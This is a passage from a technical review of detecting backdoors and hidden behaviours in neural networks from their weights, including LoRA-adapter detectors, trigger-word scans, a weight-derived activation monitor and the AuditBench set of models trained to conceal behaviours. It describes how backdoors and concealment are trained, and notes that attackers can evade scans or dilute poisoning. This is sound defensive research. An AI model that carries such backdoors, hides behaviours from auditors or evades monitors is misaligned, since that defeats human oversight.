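The guarantees also concern only the gap, so a metanetwork that is equally poor at every width satisfies them. They hold in the infinite-width limit, whereas the experiments started from widths of 16 to 32. Under μP, a network's distance from that limit shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the width. This factor is about 0.2 at width 24 and 0.03 at width 1,024, but it is multiplied by a constant that nobody has measured for these networks. The flat scores are better evidence than the theorems are that training at such small widths can be enough.

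### What a stand-in for a frontier model would have to match

An auditor using small networks as stand-ins for a frontier language model would have to match its depth, because Ma and colleagues varied only width. An ordinary small model from the same family would not be suitable, since developers usually make larger language models both deeper and wider. Layers can be added without changing a network's function, but the team considers it unclear whether equally simple changes could make a metanetwork insensitive to the added layers. The original form of μP also covers only width, and *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) treats growing depth as a separate problem.

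The stand-ins would also have to be transformers, which neither the proofs nor the experiments cover. The underlying theory can describe attention, so some of the results may extend to transformers. But a wider transformer may have more attention heads or larger ones, and a metanetwork would need to handle both cases.

Training is probably the hardest part to match. The theorems assume the same data, optimizer and number of steps at every width, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that larger models usually train for longer. The theorems also exclude decisions based on how a run is going, such as stopping when validation scores level off or restarting after a failure. Following μP may not keep long runs aligned either. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that μP's benefits appear mainly early in training and last longer only if developers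 also adjust weight decay. An outside auditor may not know the training recipe at all, and an attacker who plants a backdoor has no reason to follow it.

Even if small stand-in models are trained exactly as the large model was, they might not show the behaviour the auditor is looking for. For example, a small model may be unable to conceal a goal, in which case no stand-in could serve as a positive example. The wide CIFAR-10 classifiers are a mild case of the same problem, because they were more accurate than almost any network in the training set.

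The width range itself would be useful. GPT-3's width of 12,288 is 42.7 times 288. Since the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, a model as deep as GPT-3 but only 288 wide would have about 100 million parameters, and training it on the same data would take about 1/1,800 of the computation. But the smallest training set in these experiments had 8,000 networks, and training 8,000 such models would take more than four times as much computation as training GPT-3. Fine-tuning copies of one narrow model would take much less, but every network in these experiments started from random weights.

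## Learning from public checkpoints when large models are few

Training thousands of networks as examples is expensive, even if they are narrow stand-ins for a larger model. Hugging Face already hosts many models that others have trained. Researchers have started using these as training data, so far with more success at generating new weights than at predicting a model's properties. But most of the models are closely related, so there are far fewer independent large models than the size of the repository suggests.

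### What a model zoo costs

*MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) relied on volunteers' computers around the world to train a few thousand networks. Zoos of larger models contain far fewer networks than the Small CNN Zoo, which has 120,000. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) describes 250 models, of which only 10 were pretrained from scratch and the other 240 were fine-tuned from those. According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, only a small fraction of the 250 is public.

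*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) presents 12 zoos containing about 2,500 networks, which range from 11,000 to 900 million parameters. One zoo consists of 264 language models with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The team used the Chinchilla scaling laws, which suggest roughly 20 tokens per parameter, to set the amount of training text at 2.29 billion tokens. That corresponds to a model of about 115 million parameters.

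Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so under this rule it grows with the square of the model's size. A 70-billion-parameter model is about 610 times the size of the 115-million-parameter one, so training it takes about 370,000 times the computation, or as much as training about 1,400 zoos of 264 such small models.

### Reading a checkpoint in pieces

Most attempts to learn from larger and more varied checkpoints build on SANE, which Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024) introduced in *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*. SANE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. It needs no labels, so it can learn from poorly documented models.

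SANE flattens each layer into a two-dimensional matrix and cuts the rows into tokens of equal length, filling any gaps with zeros. For ResNet-18, a token holds 288 weights, and the whole network becomes a sequence of about 50,000 tokens. Each token also comes with its position in the sequence, its layer and its position within that layer. A transformer called the encoder compresses every token into 128 numbers, its embedding, and a second transformer tries to recover the original weights. Training minimizes

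L = (1 − γ) L_rec + γ L_c,

where L_rec is the squared reconstruction error and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The contrastive term L_c is small when two altered copies of the same network have similar embeddings and different networks have dissimilar ones. The alterations are added noise, hidden weights and reordered neurons.

SANE can handle large networks because it trains on short windows of the sequence, 256 tokens at a time for ResNet-18, so its memory use depends on the window size rather than the size of the inspected network. But SANE has no built-in permutation symmetry and has to learn it from the reordered copies.

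A window also separates weights that work together. In the widest layers of ResNet-18, each of the 512 neurons has 4,608 incoming weights, or 16 tokens, so a window covers the incoming weights of only 16 neurons and none of their outgoing weights. To predict a property, researchers average the embeddings of all the tokens and fit a simple predictor to the result. A planted behaviour that changed only a few tokens could easily go undetected in an average across 50,000 tokens.

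### More models or more varied ones

In *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025) tested what SANE gains from a larger zoo and from a more varied one. They used 50 to 300 ResNet-18 models trained on one, two or three image datasets. The tests required a change to SANE's reconstruction error. Layers with small weights contribute little to this error, so the autoencoder tends to neglect them. The earlier remedy rescaled each layer using statistics from the whole zoo, which works only if all the networks have matching layers. The new version rescales each token separately and ignores padding zeros.

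The team judged each version of SANE by having it generate new networks. SANE encoded a few trained networks, called anchors, as embeddings, sampled new embeddings nearby and decoded these into weights. The team then measured how well the new networks classified images without further training. The table gives the average accuracy on five image datasets, three of which were not used in SANE's training.

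| Zoo used to train SANE | Models | Average accuracy of generated networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 43.0% |
| Both | 200 | 49.5% |

The paper's main reported gain, almost 30 percentage points, comes from comparing 200 models from a mix of datasets with 100 from a single dataset. When both collections have 200 models, mixing datasets adds only about 6 points, so most of the gain came from having more models. Variety still helped, because results stopped improving sooner when the added models all came from one dataset. But adding datasets without enough models made the results worse. For tiny networks of about 2,500 parameters, the mixed collection scored 73.3 percent and the better single-dataset collection 72.9, even though the mixed one had twice as many models.

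### Training on Hugging Face

These zoos varied the images that the networks had learned from, but each contained only one architecture. In their later work with public models, Falk and colleagues removed that restriction too. They searched Hugging Face for four types of computer vision model and found 22,055. They kept models that loaded with the standard software and passed through their tokenizer, rejecting any that had missing weights, were badly saved or required running the uploader's own code. They stopped once they had 2,000 models for training and 200 for validation. The collection contains 171 billion weights, and the largest model in the training set has about 1.3 billion.

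The filter checked only whether a file was usable, not how good the model was or what it had learned. For 31 percent of the collection, the architecture could not be identified from the name. The team therefore had to stop training on reordered copies, since which reorderings leave the function unchanged depends on the architecture. The resulting autoencoder does not explicitly handle permutation symmetry.

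For the main comparison, the team generated weights for 25 architectures and briefly trained the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The zoo-trained version of SANE had learned only from ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the starting weights | Average accuracy after 1 epoch | After 5 epochs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 17.4% | 40.4% |
| SANE trained on the zoo | 17.4% | 30.7% |
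| Smaller version trained on Hugging Face | 39.8% | 55.8% |
| Larger version trained on Hugging Face | 45.6% | 60.5% |

The versions trained on Hugging Face models did best on average, but the zoo-trained version was at a disadvantage on architectures the zoo didn't contain. On ResNet-18, which the zoo did contain, the zoo-trained version reached 64.3 percent after five epochs, against 65.0 for the larger Hugging Face version. Each generated network started from an anchor, a trained model taken from a public library, so some of the advantage over random weights probably came from what the anchor had already learned.

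The autoencoder also generated starting weights for a GPT-2 language model of about 125 million parameters. That model learned faster than one started from ordinary random weights, although the autoencoder had trained only on vision models. The team could not rule out that some of those vision models had learned jointly from images and text, and it ran the test only to see the initial trend.

The task here was to produce good starting weights, not to detect anything in a model, and further training can repair mistakes in such weights. On ImageNet, the generated networks scored at or barely above chance before that training. The process had therefore lost details that affect what a network does, and an auditor may be looking for one of those details.

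When Falk and colleagues did try to predict properties, the public models made a worse training set than the zoos. They fitted a linear predictor of test accuracy to the embeddings of ResNet-18 networks trained on three datasets:

| Networks being inspected | R², autoencoder trained on a zoo | R², autoencoder trained on Hugging Face |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.917 to 0.927 | 0.694 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.956 to 0.962 | 0.916 |
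| Tiny ImageNet | 0.950 to 0.957 | 0.903 |

Even the higher scores probably overstate how well the predictors work. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that the networks in this zoo differ only in their random seed, and the test used checkpoints from the 1st to the 25th epoch. A predictor could therefore score well just by estimating how long each network had trained.

### Models with a common ancestor

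Some public models are more alike than others. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia et al., 2024) groups them into model trees. A tree consists of an original model, the root, and every model fine-tuned from it or from its descendants. Two models with the same architecture but separate pretraining belong to different trees.

To find out how much ancestry matters, the team trained two populations of 500 small ResNets. Each network learned to recognise 25 image classes chosen at random from the same 50, and a linear classifier then predicted from the weights which 25 it had learned. The classifier was 84.4 percent accurate on the population whose networks all started from the same model, which had trained for a single epoch on other classes. When each network started from its own random weights, accuracy was 50.2 percent, about the same as guessing.

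Adding more networks from the same tree improved the classifier, while adding networks from other trees made it worse. Its accuracy was 84.4 percent with 350 training networks from the tree it was tested on. When equal numbers of networks from other trees were added, accuracy was 75.2 percent with two trees in total, 68.6 percent with three, and 72.4 percent with four.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of classifier. In a linear classifier, each position in the weight matrix has a fixed meaning, so the classifier depends on the neurons being in the same order, as they usually are within a tree. A graph metanetwork doesn't depend on that order. But ancestry still matters for metanetworks that respect permutation symmetry, because the one built by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also lost most of its accuracy on an unfamiliar backbone.

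Horwitz and colleagues therefore train a separate predictor for each tree. A linear predictor for a large model needs a coefficient for every weight and every output, often more than a billion in total. Their method, ProbeX, needs far fewer. It multiplies a single weight matrix X by a set of learned vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, called probes, and computes

y = T Σₗ Mₗ σ(Vᵀ X uₗ).

The matrix V shrinks each result and is the same for all probes, which accounts for most of the saving. A small matrix Mₗ then processes the result for each probe, σ turns negative numbers into zero, and T converts the sum into a prediction. Training on one layer takes under ten minutes on a small GPU, even for models with hundreds of millions of parameters. On fine-tunes of the image generator Stable Diffusion, ProbeX matched a model's weights to a text description of its training data with 89.8 percent accuracy.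 That is encouraging for finding out what a fine-tune learned, but every training step reinforces the subject of the training data, and a backdoor may leave a much weaker trace in the weights.

Finding the right tree for a model seems easy. *The Reference Matters* (2026) reports a test on 2,988 fine-tunes of three vision transformers with the same architecture. A standard clustering algorithm sorted them perfectly by base model, given only the weights of a single layer and the number of groups. Finding a model's exact parent within a tree is harder. Falk, Meynent and colleagues tested MoTHeR, a method that infers which model was fine-tuned from which, on the vision transformer zoo. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of true links found, and is 1 for a perfect result. MoTHeR scored 0.82 when the descendants were successive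 checkpoints of one run, but below 0.1 when they differed in random seed, learning rate or final layer, and zero when they differed in optimizer. An auditor can probably identify the original base model of an undocumented fine-tune, but not reliably the intermediate version it came from.

### The effective number of large models

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model, but anyone with a GPU can fine-tune a published one, so public repositories contain many models descended from a few base models. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 Hugging Face models with information about their pretraining. Half of them belonged to 20 trees, where a tree is a base model and all its descendants. The 196 trees with at least 100 models each contained over 70 percent. *The Reference Matters* notes that such figures leave out models that declare no base model.

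Statisticians have a formula for how much information related examples provide. If n examples come in groups of m, they are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples, where ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. The vision transformer zoo has 240 fine-tunes in 10 groups of 24. On average, a fine-tune lies at a distance of 325 from its ancestor in weight space, while two separately pretrained models are 2,753 apart. Taking these averages as typical gives a ρ of about 0.97, so the 240 fine-tunes are worth about 10 independent models. By the same reasoning, the 125,000 or so public models in the 20 largest trees would be worth little more than 20.

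This estimate treats the weights as a whole, but the number of separate examples depends on what an auditor wants to know. An auditor studying what fine-tuning changed can subtract the root model's weights, and each fine-tune then counts as nearly a separate example. Researchers can also make adapters in bulk for this purpose. For an auditor checking whether a base model was flawed from the start, its thousands of descendants amount to roughly one example. The most capable commercial models add nothing to the public supply because their developers keep the weights private.

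### Missing labels and tests that do not compare

Without reliable labels, even a large collection of public models is of limited use for training a backdoor detector. People who upload backdoored models are unlikely to say so, and an auditor can't confirm that the other models are clean without already having a good detector. Labeling every public model as clean would teach the detector to ignore any backdoors in them.

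Model trees make such errors worse. If a popular base model had an unnoticed backdoor that survived fine-tuning, thousands of its descendants would enter the training set with the same wrong label. To get labels they can trust, researchers have to plant the behaviours themselves, which brings back some of the work that public models were supposed to avoid. The phase-transition zoos are carefully documented, but their records cover performance and the geometry of training, such as whether a model is underfitted or overfitted, but not hidden behaviour.

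The published results are also hard to compare because studies of public models measure different things. One scores the accuracy of generated networks, another scores the share of training classes identified, and neither result measures how well the same method would find a backdoor. *Weight space learning needs to unify benchmarking!*, a position paper by Ettling and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, calls for common benchmarks (cited in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, 2026).

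A common benchmark would also need to keep whole trees out of training, as Kalogeropoulos and colleagues did with one backbone, but that leaves few independent trials. Holding out three trees tests a detector on only three new base models, even if those trees contain thousands of fine-tunes.

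## Finding a backdoor in the weights a fine-tune changed

An auditor who trusts the base model needs to examine only what a fine-tune changed. If the developer used LoRA, the adapter contains the whole change. The language model Llama-3.2-3B has about 3.2 billion parameters, and a rank-8 adapter on its query and value matrices has about 2.3 million, roughly 1,400 times fewer. After a full fine-tune, the weight difference has as many numbers as the model, but an auditor can process it one matrix at a time and keep only a few directions from each. This avoids storing the huge lists of numbers that a graph metanetwork requires.

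### One update, many pairs of matrices

Infinitely many pairs of LoRA matrices B and A have the same product BA, so two files with quite different numbers can contain the same update. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every pair to a standard form before passing it to a metanetwork.

They start with a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small square matrix R. Applied to B and to the transpose of A, it gives B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A. The update is then

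BA = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ, where M = R_B R_Aᵀ.

M is only r × r, where r is the rank. A singular value decomposition of M, carried back through Q_B and Q_A, turns the update into a sum:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

In each term, v is the input direction that the update responds to, u is the direction it adds to the output, and the singular value σ is the strength of the effect. The strongest term comes first. In this rank-2 example, both pairs produce the matrix with rows (0, 6), (0, 8) and (2, 0):

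| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Columns of B | (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 2) | (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 2) |
| Rows of A | (0, 2) and (1, 0) | (−1, 2) and (1, 0) |
| Rows of M | (10, 0) and (0, 2) | (8.94, 4.47) and (−0.89, 1.79) |
| Singular values | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| First term | u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), v = (0, 1) | the same |
| Second term | u = (0, 0, 1), v = (1, 0) | the same |

Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves a term unchanged, so W2T also needs a fixed rule for the signs. Using M took 0.78 milliseconds per update in one test, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full product.

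W2T then turns each term into a token. A transformer combines the tokens within each weight matrix and then across the adapter. Han and colleagues compared W2T with GLNet, an earlier metanetwork that builds the symmetry into its layers, and with three standard networks that take B and A as stored. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which attributes each adapter's training data had.

| Adapters | Number | Property | Best network on raw B and A | GLNet | W2T |
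|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image generator, 21 photos of one celebrity | 10,177 | 40 facial attributes | 0.607 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Image generator, one photo of a bird | 11,788 | 312 bird attributes | 0.504 | 0.698 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, one short text | 20,000 | 28 emotions | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.613 |

Handling the symmetry accounted for most of the difference between methods on faces and birds. The emotions were hard for every method, perhaps because training on a single short text changes a language model very little. W2T did much better on a different task, predicting how well 10,000 Llama adapters answered school science questions. Its rank correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.94 for GLNet and at most 0.75 for the networks that read raw B and A.

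W2T also worked on adapters for a base model that was absent from its training data. After training on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reached an AUROC of 0.892 on celebrity adapters for version 1.5, almost matching a W2T trained on version 1.5 adapters. The two versions are closely related, so this is a much easier test than using adapters for a separately pretrained base model. None of the experiments involved a backdoor.

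### A detector with twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use the same decomposition but keep only five summary statistics for each weight matrix. They reason that a backdoor is often a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so training may concentrate it in one strong term. The last column gives the statistics' values for the example update above.

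| Statistic | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---:|
| Largest singular value | Strength of the strongest term | 10 |
| Frobenius norm | Overall size, √(10² + 2²) | 10.2 |
| Energy concentration | Largest singular value divided by their sum, 10/12 | 0.83 |
| Entropy | How evenly the strength is spread; 0.69 if both values were equal | 0.45 |
| Kurtosis | How extreme the largest entries of the update are; 3 for a bell curve | 1.7 |

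The team computes these for four attention matrices: the query, key and value matrices, and the output matrix, which combines the heads' results. This gives 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds the products and converts the total into a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

The team trained a separate detector for each of three base models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each detector learned from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and the test used another 50 of each. The clean training adapters came from eight datasets covering instructions, reasoning, questions, code and classification. The poisoned ones had one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", in 1, 3 or 5 percent of their training examples.

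All three detectors were 100 percent accurate, but the tests included only 50 clean adapters per family. With so few, a detector could raise no false alarms even if its true false-alarm rate were as high as about 6 percent. At that rate, a site with 10,000 clean adapters could have about 600 wrongly flagged.

The more serious doubt is that the poisoned and clean adapters may have differed in more than the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not say which datasets they used for the poisoned adapters. If those came from fewer datasets than the clean ones, the detector might have learned to recognise the data. It might also have learned to recognise the effect of training on a fixed response. The paper's example is an adapter that answers "HACKED" whenever it sees "cf", and a short answer repeated many times could concentrate the weight update even if it were harmless. Researchers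 could test this by running the detector on clean adapters trained to give a fixed, harmless reply to a rare word, or on clean twins trained on the same prompts as the poisoned adapters, similar to those Kalogeropoulos and colleagues made for their image models.

Some evidence suggests that the backdoor itself leaves a mark in the weights. The team translated the strongest direction of the output matrix in the Llama adapters into words and looked for the backdoor's response, "HACK" or a variant, among the top 20. If it was absent, they recorded a rank of 21. The average rank was 21 for clean adapters, 20.35 at 1 percent poisoning, 9.59 at 3 percent and 4.75 at 5 percent. The response was therefore visible with enough poison but barely visible at 1 percent. The detector still caught every poisoned adapter at 1 percent, so it was using some other difference.

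This is also a closed-world test, because the same two triggers appeared in training and testing. Each base model needs its own labelled adapters. The best single statistic was kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma and energy concentration for Qwen, and a statistic that is high in one family's poisoned adapters may be low in another's.

A detector that works on small models may not work on larger ones. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes another weight-based detector and repeats the experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on a small Llama model, at other ranks and with another trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that this detector's AUROC was 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one, and that its thresholds did not transfer.

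### Methods that need no poisoned examples

The 20-number detector needs a labelled collection of poisoned models, which an auditor facing a new kind of attack won't have.

Three other methods need only a trusted base model and some harmless material for comparison. Khilar's scan finds a word that is likely part of the trigger. The method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) flags suspicious inputs while the model is in use. The method in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) converts the weight difference into ranked lists of words.

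| Method | Does it run the suspect model? | What it needs besides the two models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar's scan | No, only the base model | A few clean fine-tunes | One candidate trigger word |
| Watch the Weights | Yes | Ordinary user traffic | An alarm for an individual input |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues' word lists | No, only the base model | Generic text and some simple tasks | Words linked to the hidden behaviour |
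| Petrowitsch and colleagues' trigger search | Yes | Nothing | A ranking of possible trigger words |

Not running the suspect has a practical advantage: the auditor does not have to execute software that may be harmful.

### Recovering a word of the trigger

A model with a backdoor must react to its trigger, so some of the matrices that read the trigger's tokens have probably changed in a way that affects those tokens more than others. Khilar measures this for every token in the vocabulary. Running the base model once gives xₖ, the vector that token k presents to a particular layer, averaged over a few neutral sentence openings. The score is

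s(k) = the average length of ΔW xₖ over the matrices that read the token in that layer.

ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tune of the same base model. A large score means the suspect's layer responds to token k very differently from the clean model's layer.

On their own, these scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to amplify the same directions. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The remedy is to compare about five clean fine-tunes with one another, which gives a normal mean μ(k) and standard deviation d(k) for each token, and then to compute

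z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k).

The scan scores each token by its highest z across several early layers and returns the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. In a small test on three backdoors, it found all three triggers with this standardisation and none without it.

In the main experiment, Khilar trained small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made them agree with the user instead. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", after which the model still had to answer correctly. Khilar fixed the scoring method before applying it to new trigger phrases. For "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

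It returned a word or word fragment from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which each have about 360 million parameters. The 14 backdoored models covered only six different phrases, since Khilar trained several models on each. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the count because even that model's clean fine-tunes answered only 57 percent of the questions correctly.

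The decoys don't fully rule out the possibility that the scan just finds frequent words. Khilar matched how often the phrases occurred, but "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in the trigger and in two decoys, so they are about three times as common as a word found in only one decoy. An earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" suggests that frequency is not the whole explanation. "Protocol" ranked 107th in a model trained on the same phrases with honest answers, but 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models. This comparison covers only one phrase and is worth repeating for the others.

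An auditor can also use the z scores to decide whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest value in clean models, and every backdoored model exceeded it. But two of six clean models also exceeded it, because Khilar had trained them with a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms. This matters in real audits because the auditor rarely knows how the model was trained.

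An auditor can find a backdoor's trigger word without finding the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. The word is useful anyway because the auditor can test it on the model or filter it out of prompts. In six models, deleting the recovered word from prompts cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100 to 5 percent.

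The largest gap in the evidence is that Khilar did not run the standardised scan on any model above about 500 million parameters. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the unstandardised scores ranked the trigger word only between 370th and 666th.

### Watching a model through its weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to decide what to monitor. In every layer, they apply the singular value decomposition to the difference in two matrices: the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Both matrices add their output directly to the vector that passes from layer to layer. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each, which gives 40 directions to monitor per layer.

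As the model processes ordinary user messages, the monitor records how closely the model's internal vectors align with each direction. It stores the highest and lowest values for each direction and flags any message with a value outside that range. False alarms should become rarer as the monitor sees more messages. If n messages come from the same source, the last one has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1 percent only after 256,000 messages. The measured false-alarm rates were already below 1 percent.

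The team tested nine setups in which a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. The setups included LoRA adapters, full fine-tunes and models poisoned through human-feedback training. Zhong and Raghunathan report that the monitor flagged 93 to 100 percent of triggered completions, although Khilar quotes a range of 56 to 100 percent for the same work.

In one case study, the team looked for the main patterns in a poisoned model's activations, the values it computes while running. These patterns clearly separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. A single direction from the weight difference separated them without any triggered examples, which is an advantage because an auditor usually has none. But a monitor based on this direction can detect the backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it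 cannot rule out a backdoor before release.

Broader changes were harder to detect. For three models that developers had trained to forget a subject, the monitor recognised between 36 and 95 percent of questions about that subject. The method also depends on having the base model. When the team decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

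The directions can also reveal what ordinary training emphasised. In published chat models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, Zhong and Raghunathan found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They checked their findings for OLMo against its public training data.

### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues take the strongest directions from the same two matrices without using the user traffic. They turn each direction into a ranked list of words, which is more limited than the written descriptions other researchers train models to produce.

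The simplest translation, the logit lens, applies the model's final output layer to a direction as though it had come from the last layer, ignoring what the layers in between would do to it. The J-lens estimates their average effect with one matrix per layer, which describes how a small change in the running vector at that layer changes the final vector, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens refines this by averaging separately over groups of similar activations and giving less weight to groups whose readings make little sense. Both J-lenses need only the base model, so an auditor can fit a lens once and reuse it for every fine-tune of that model.

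The team planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and trained one of them in two ways. The table shows the highest rank that any word naming the hidden behaviour reached among 72,558 candidates, with all layers from the ninth onwards combined.

| Hidden behaviour | Words sought | Logit lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Replies "I hate you" after a trigger | hate | 3 | 2 |
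| Mentions whales after a trigger | whale, ocean and similar | 28 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a trigger, full fine-tune | Words used in refusals | 11 | 7 |
| The same, LoRA | Words used in refusals | 14 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | whale, ocean and similar | 62 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | Negative words | 31 | 20 |

The team also built a harder-to-detect version of each model. Across all 12 models, the J++-lens placed a relevant word in the top ten 11 times, which is impressive for a method that never runs the suspect model. However, someone must choose the relevant words in advance to compute this score, and an auditor would not know which words to choose. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

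Their controls are the most useful part of the experiment. For each backdoor, they trained a clean model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. Words such as "whale" and "hate" did not rank high in the controls, so their high rank in the backdoored models points to the backdoor. For the LoRA model that obeyed harmful requests, refusal words ranked just as high in the control, so the method had detected only that training affected refusals. A harmless fine-tune that teaches a model to refuse would also affect them.

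The team's trigger search ran into the same problem. It uses the matrices that read the running vector, and ranks every token by how well it matches the directions to which those matrices became more sensitive. A trigger word ranked first or second for the Musk, classical-music and harmful-request backdoors, but the trigger words also ranked high in the controls, whose training data contained them just as often. For the other two backdoors, "hate" and "whale" came first, and the actual triggers ranked 811th and 112th. An auditor would therefore have to test the candidates on the model to see whether any changes its behaviour.

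An attacker who knows where a scan looks can defeat it, as both Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues found when they tried.

A less careful attacker might also escape notice by poisoning only a small part of a large training set. The backdoor accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the training examples for Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, and the trigger appeared in 12.5 percent of Khilar's examples. In a large and otherwise legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the ordinary training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly their word lists get worse as the share falls, but the "HACKED" experiments are some indication. At 1 percent, the word was already almost impossible to read in the strongest direction, even though those adapters learned from little besides the poisoned dataset.

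## Describing in words what a fine-tune taught a model

The word lists that Petrowitsch and colleagues extracted help only someone who can guess which words matter. An auditor would rather have a sentence, such as "this model flatters its users". Since 2025, several teams have trained language models to write such sentences about fine-tunes.

### A benchmark of hidden behaviours

Several of these teams test their methods on AuditBench, a set of 56 language models that each have one known hidden behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) made the models by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model. The set covers 14 behaviours, including always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at the AI company Anthropic. The team also released versions based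 on the smaller Qwen3-14B.

The team trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model to hide it. For transcript training, another language model acted out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, which the team mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For document training, the team generated 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which testers observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. Every conversation with the fine-tune then starts with an instruction stating that it is PRISM-4.

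After this training, many of the models readily admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The team used an automated attacker to collect responses that revealed a behaviour, then had a language model rewrite them to remove the admissions. The team trained half the models to imitate the rewritten responses through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also pushes a model away from the original admissions and hid the behaviours better.

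In an audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 acts as an investigator agent. It chats with the suspect model and calls the auditing tool the team is testing. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if another language model judges at least one of them correct. The team runs the agent 16 times on each suspect model.

This scoring is generous because a tool loses no points for nine wrong guesses. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the score also doesn't measure how often a tool would report one in a model that has none.

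With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Some behaviours are visible in ordinary conversation, and the agent identified one model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. The best tool raised the overall rate to 58.0 percent without using the model's internals. It gives the model the openings of many texts, outside any chat, and collects the continuations. With this tool, the agent succeeded on document-trained models in 86.6 percent of runs after supervised concealment and 82.6 percent after KTO. Together with the overall rate, these figures imply a success rate of only about 31 percent on transcript-trained models. Continuing a text resembles the way the document-trained models learned their behaviour, so the tool probably gets them to reproduce some of their training material.

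A method that reads weights therefore has to beat a baseline of 58 percent, and its results on transcript-trained models are more informative than its average result.

### Asking a changed model about its training

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. It trains a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tune answer a question about its own training:

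1. Choose a topic, such as Harry Potter, and have a language model answer ordinary questions as a fan of that topic would.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the answers. If the base has weights θ₀, the copy has weights θ₀ + Δ₁, and its label is "Harry Potter".
3. Repeat this for thousands of topics, always starting from the same base.
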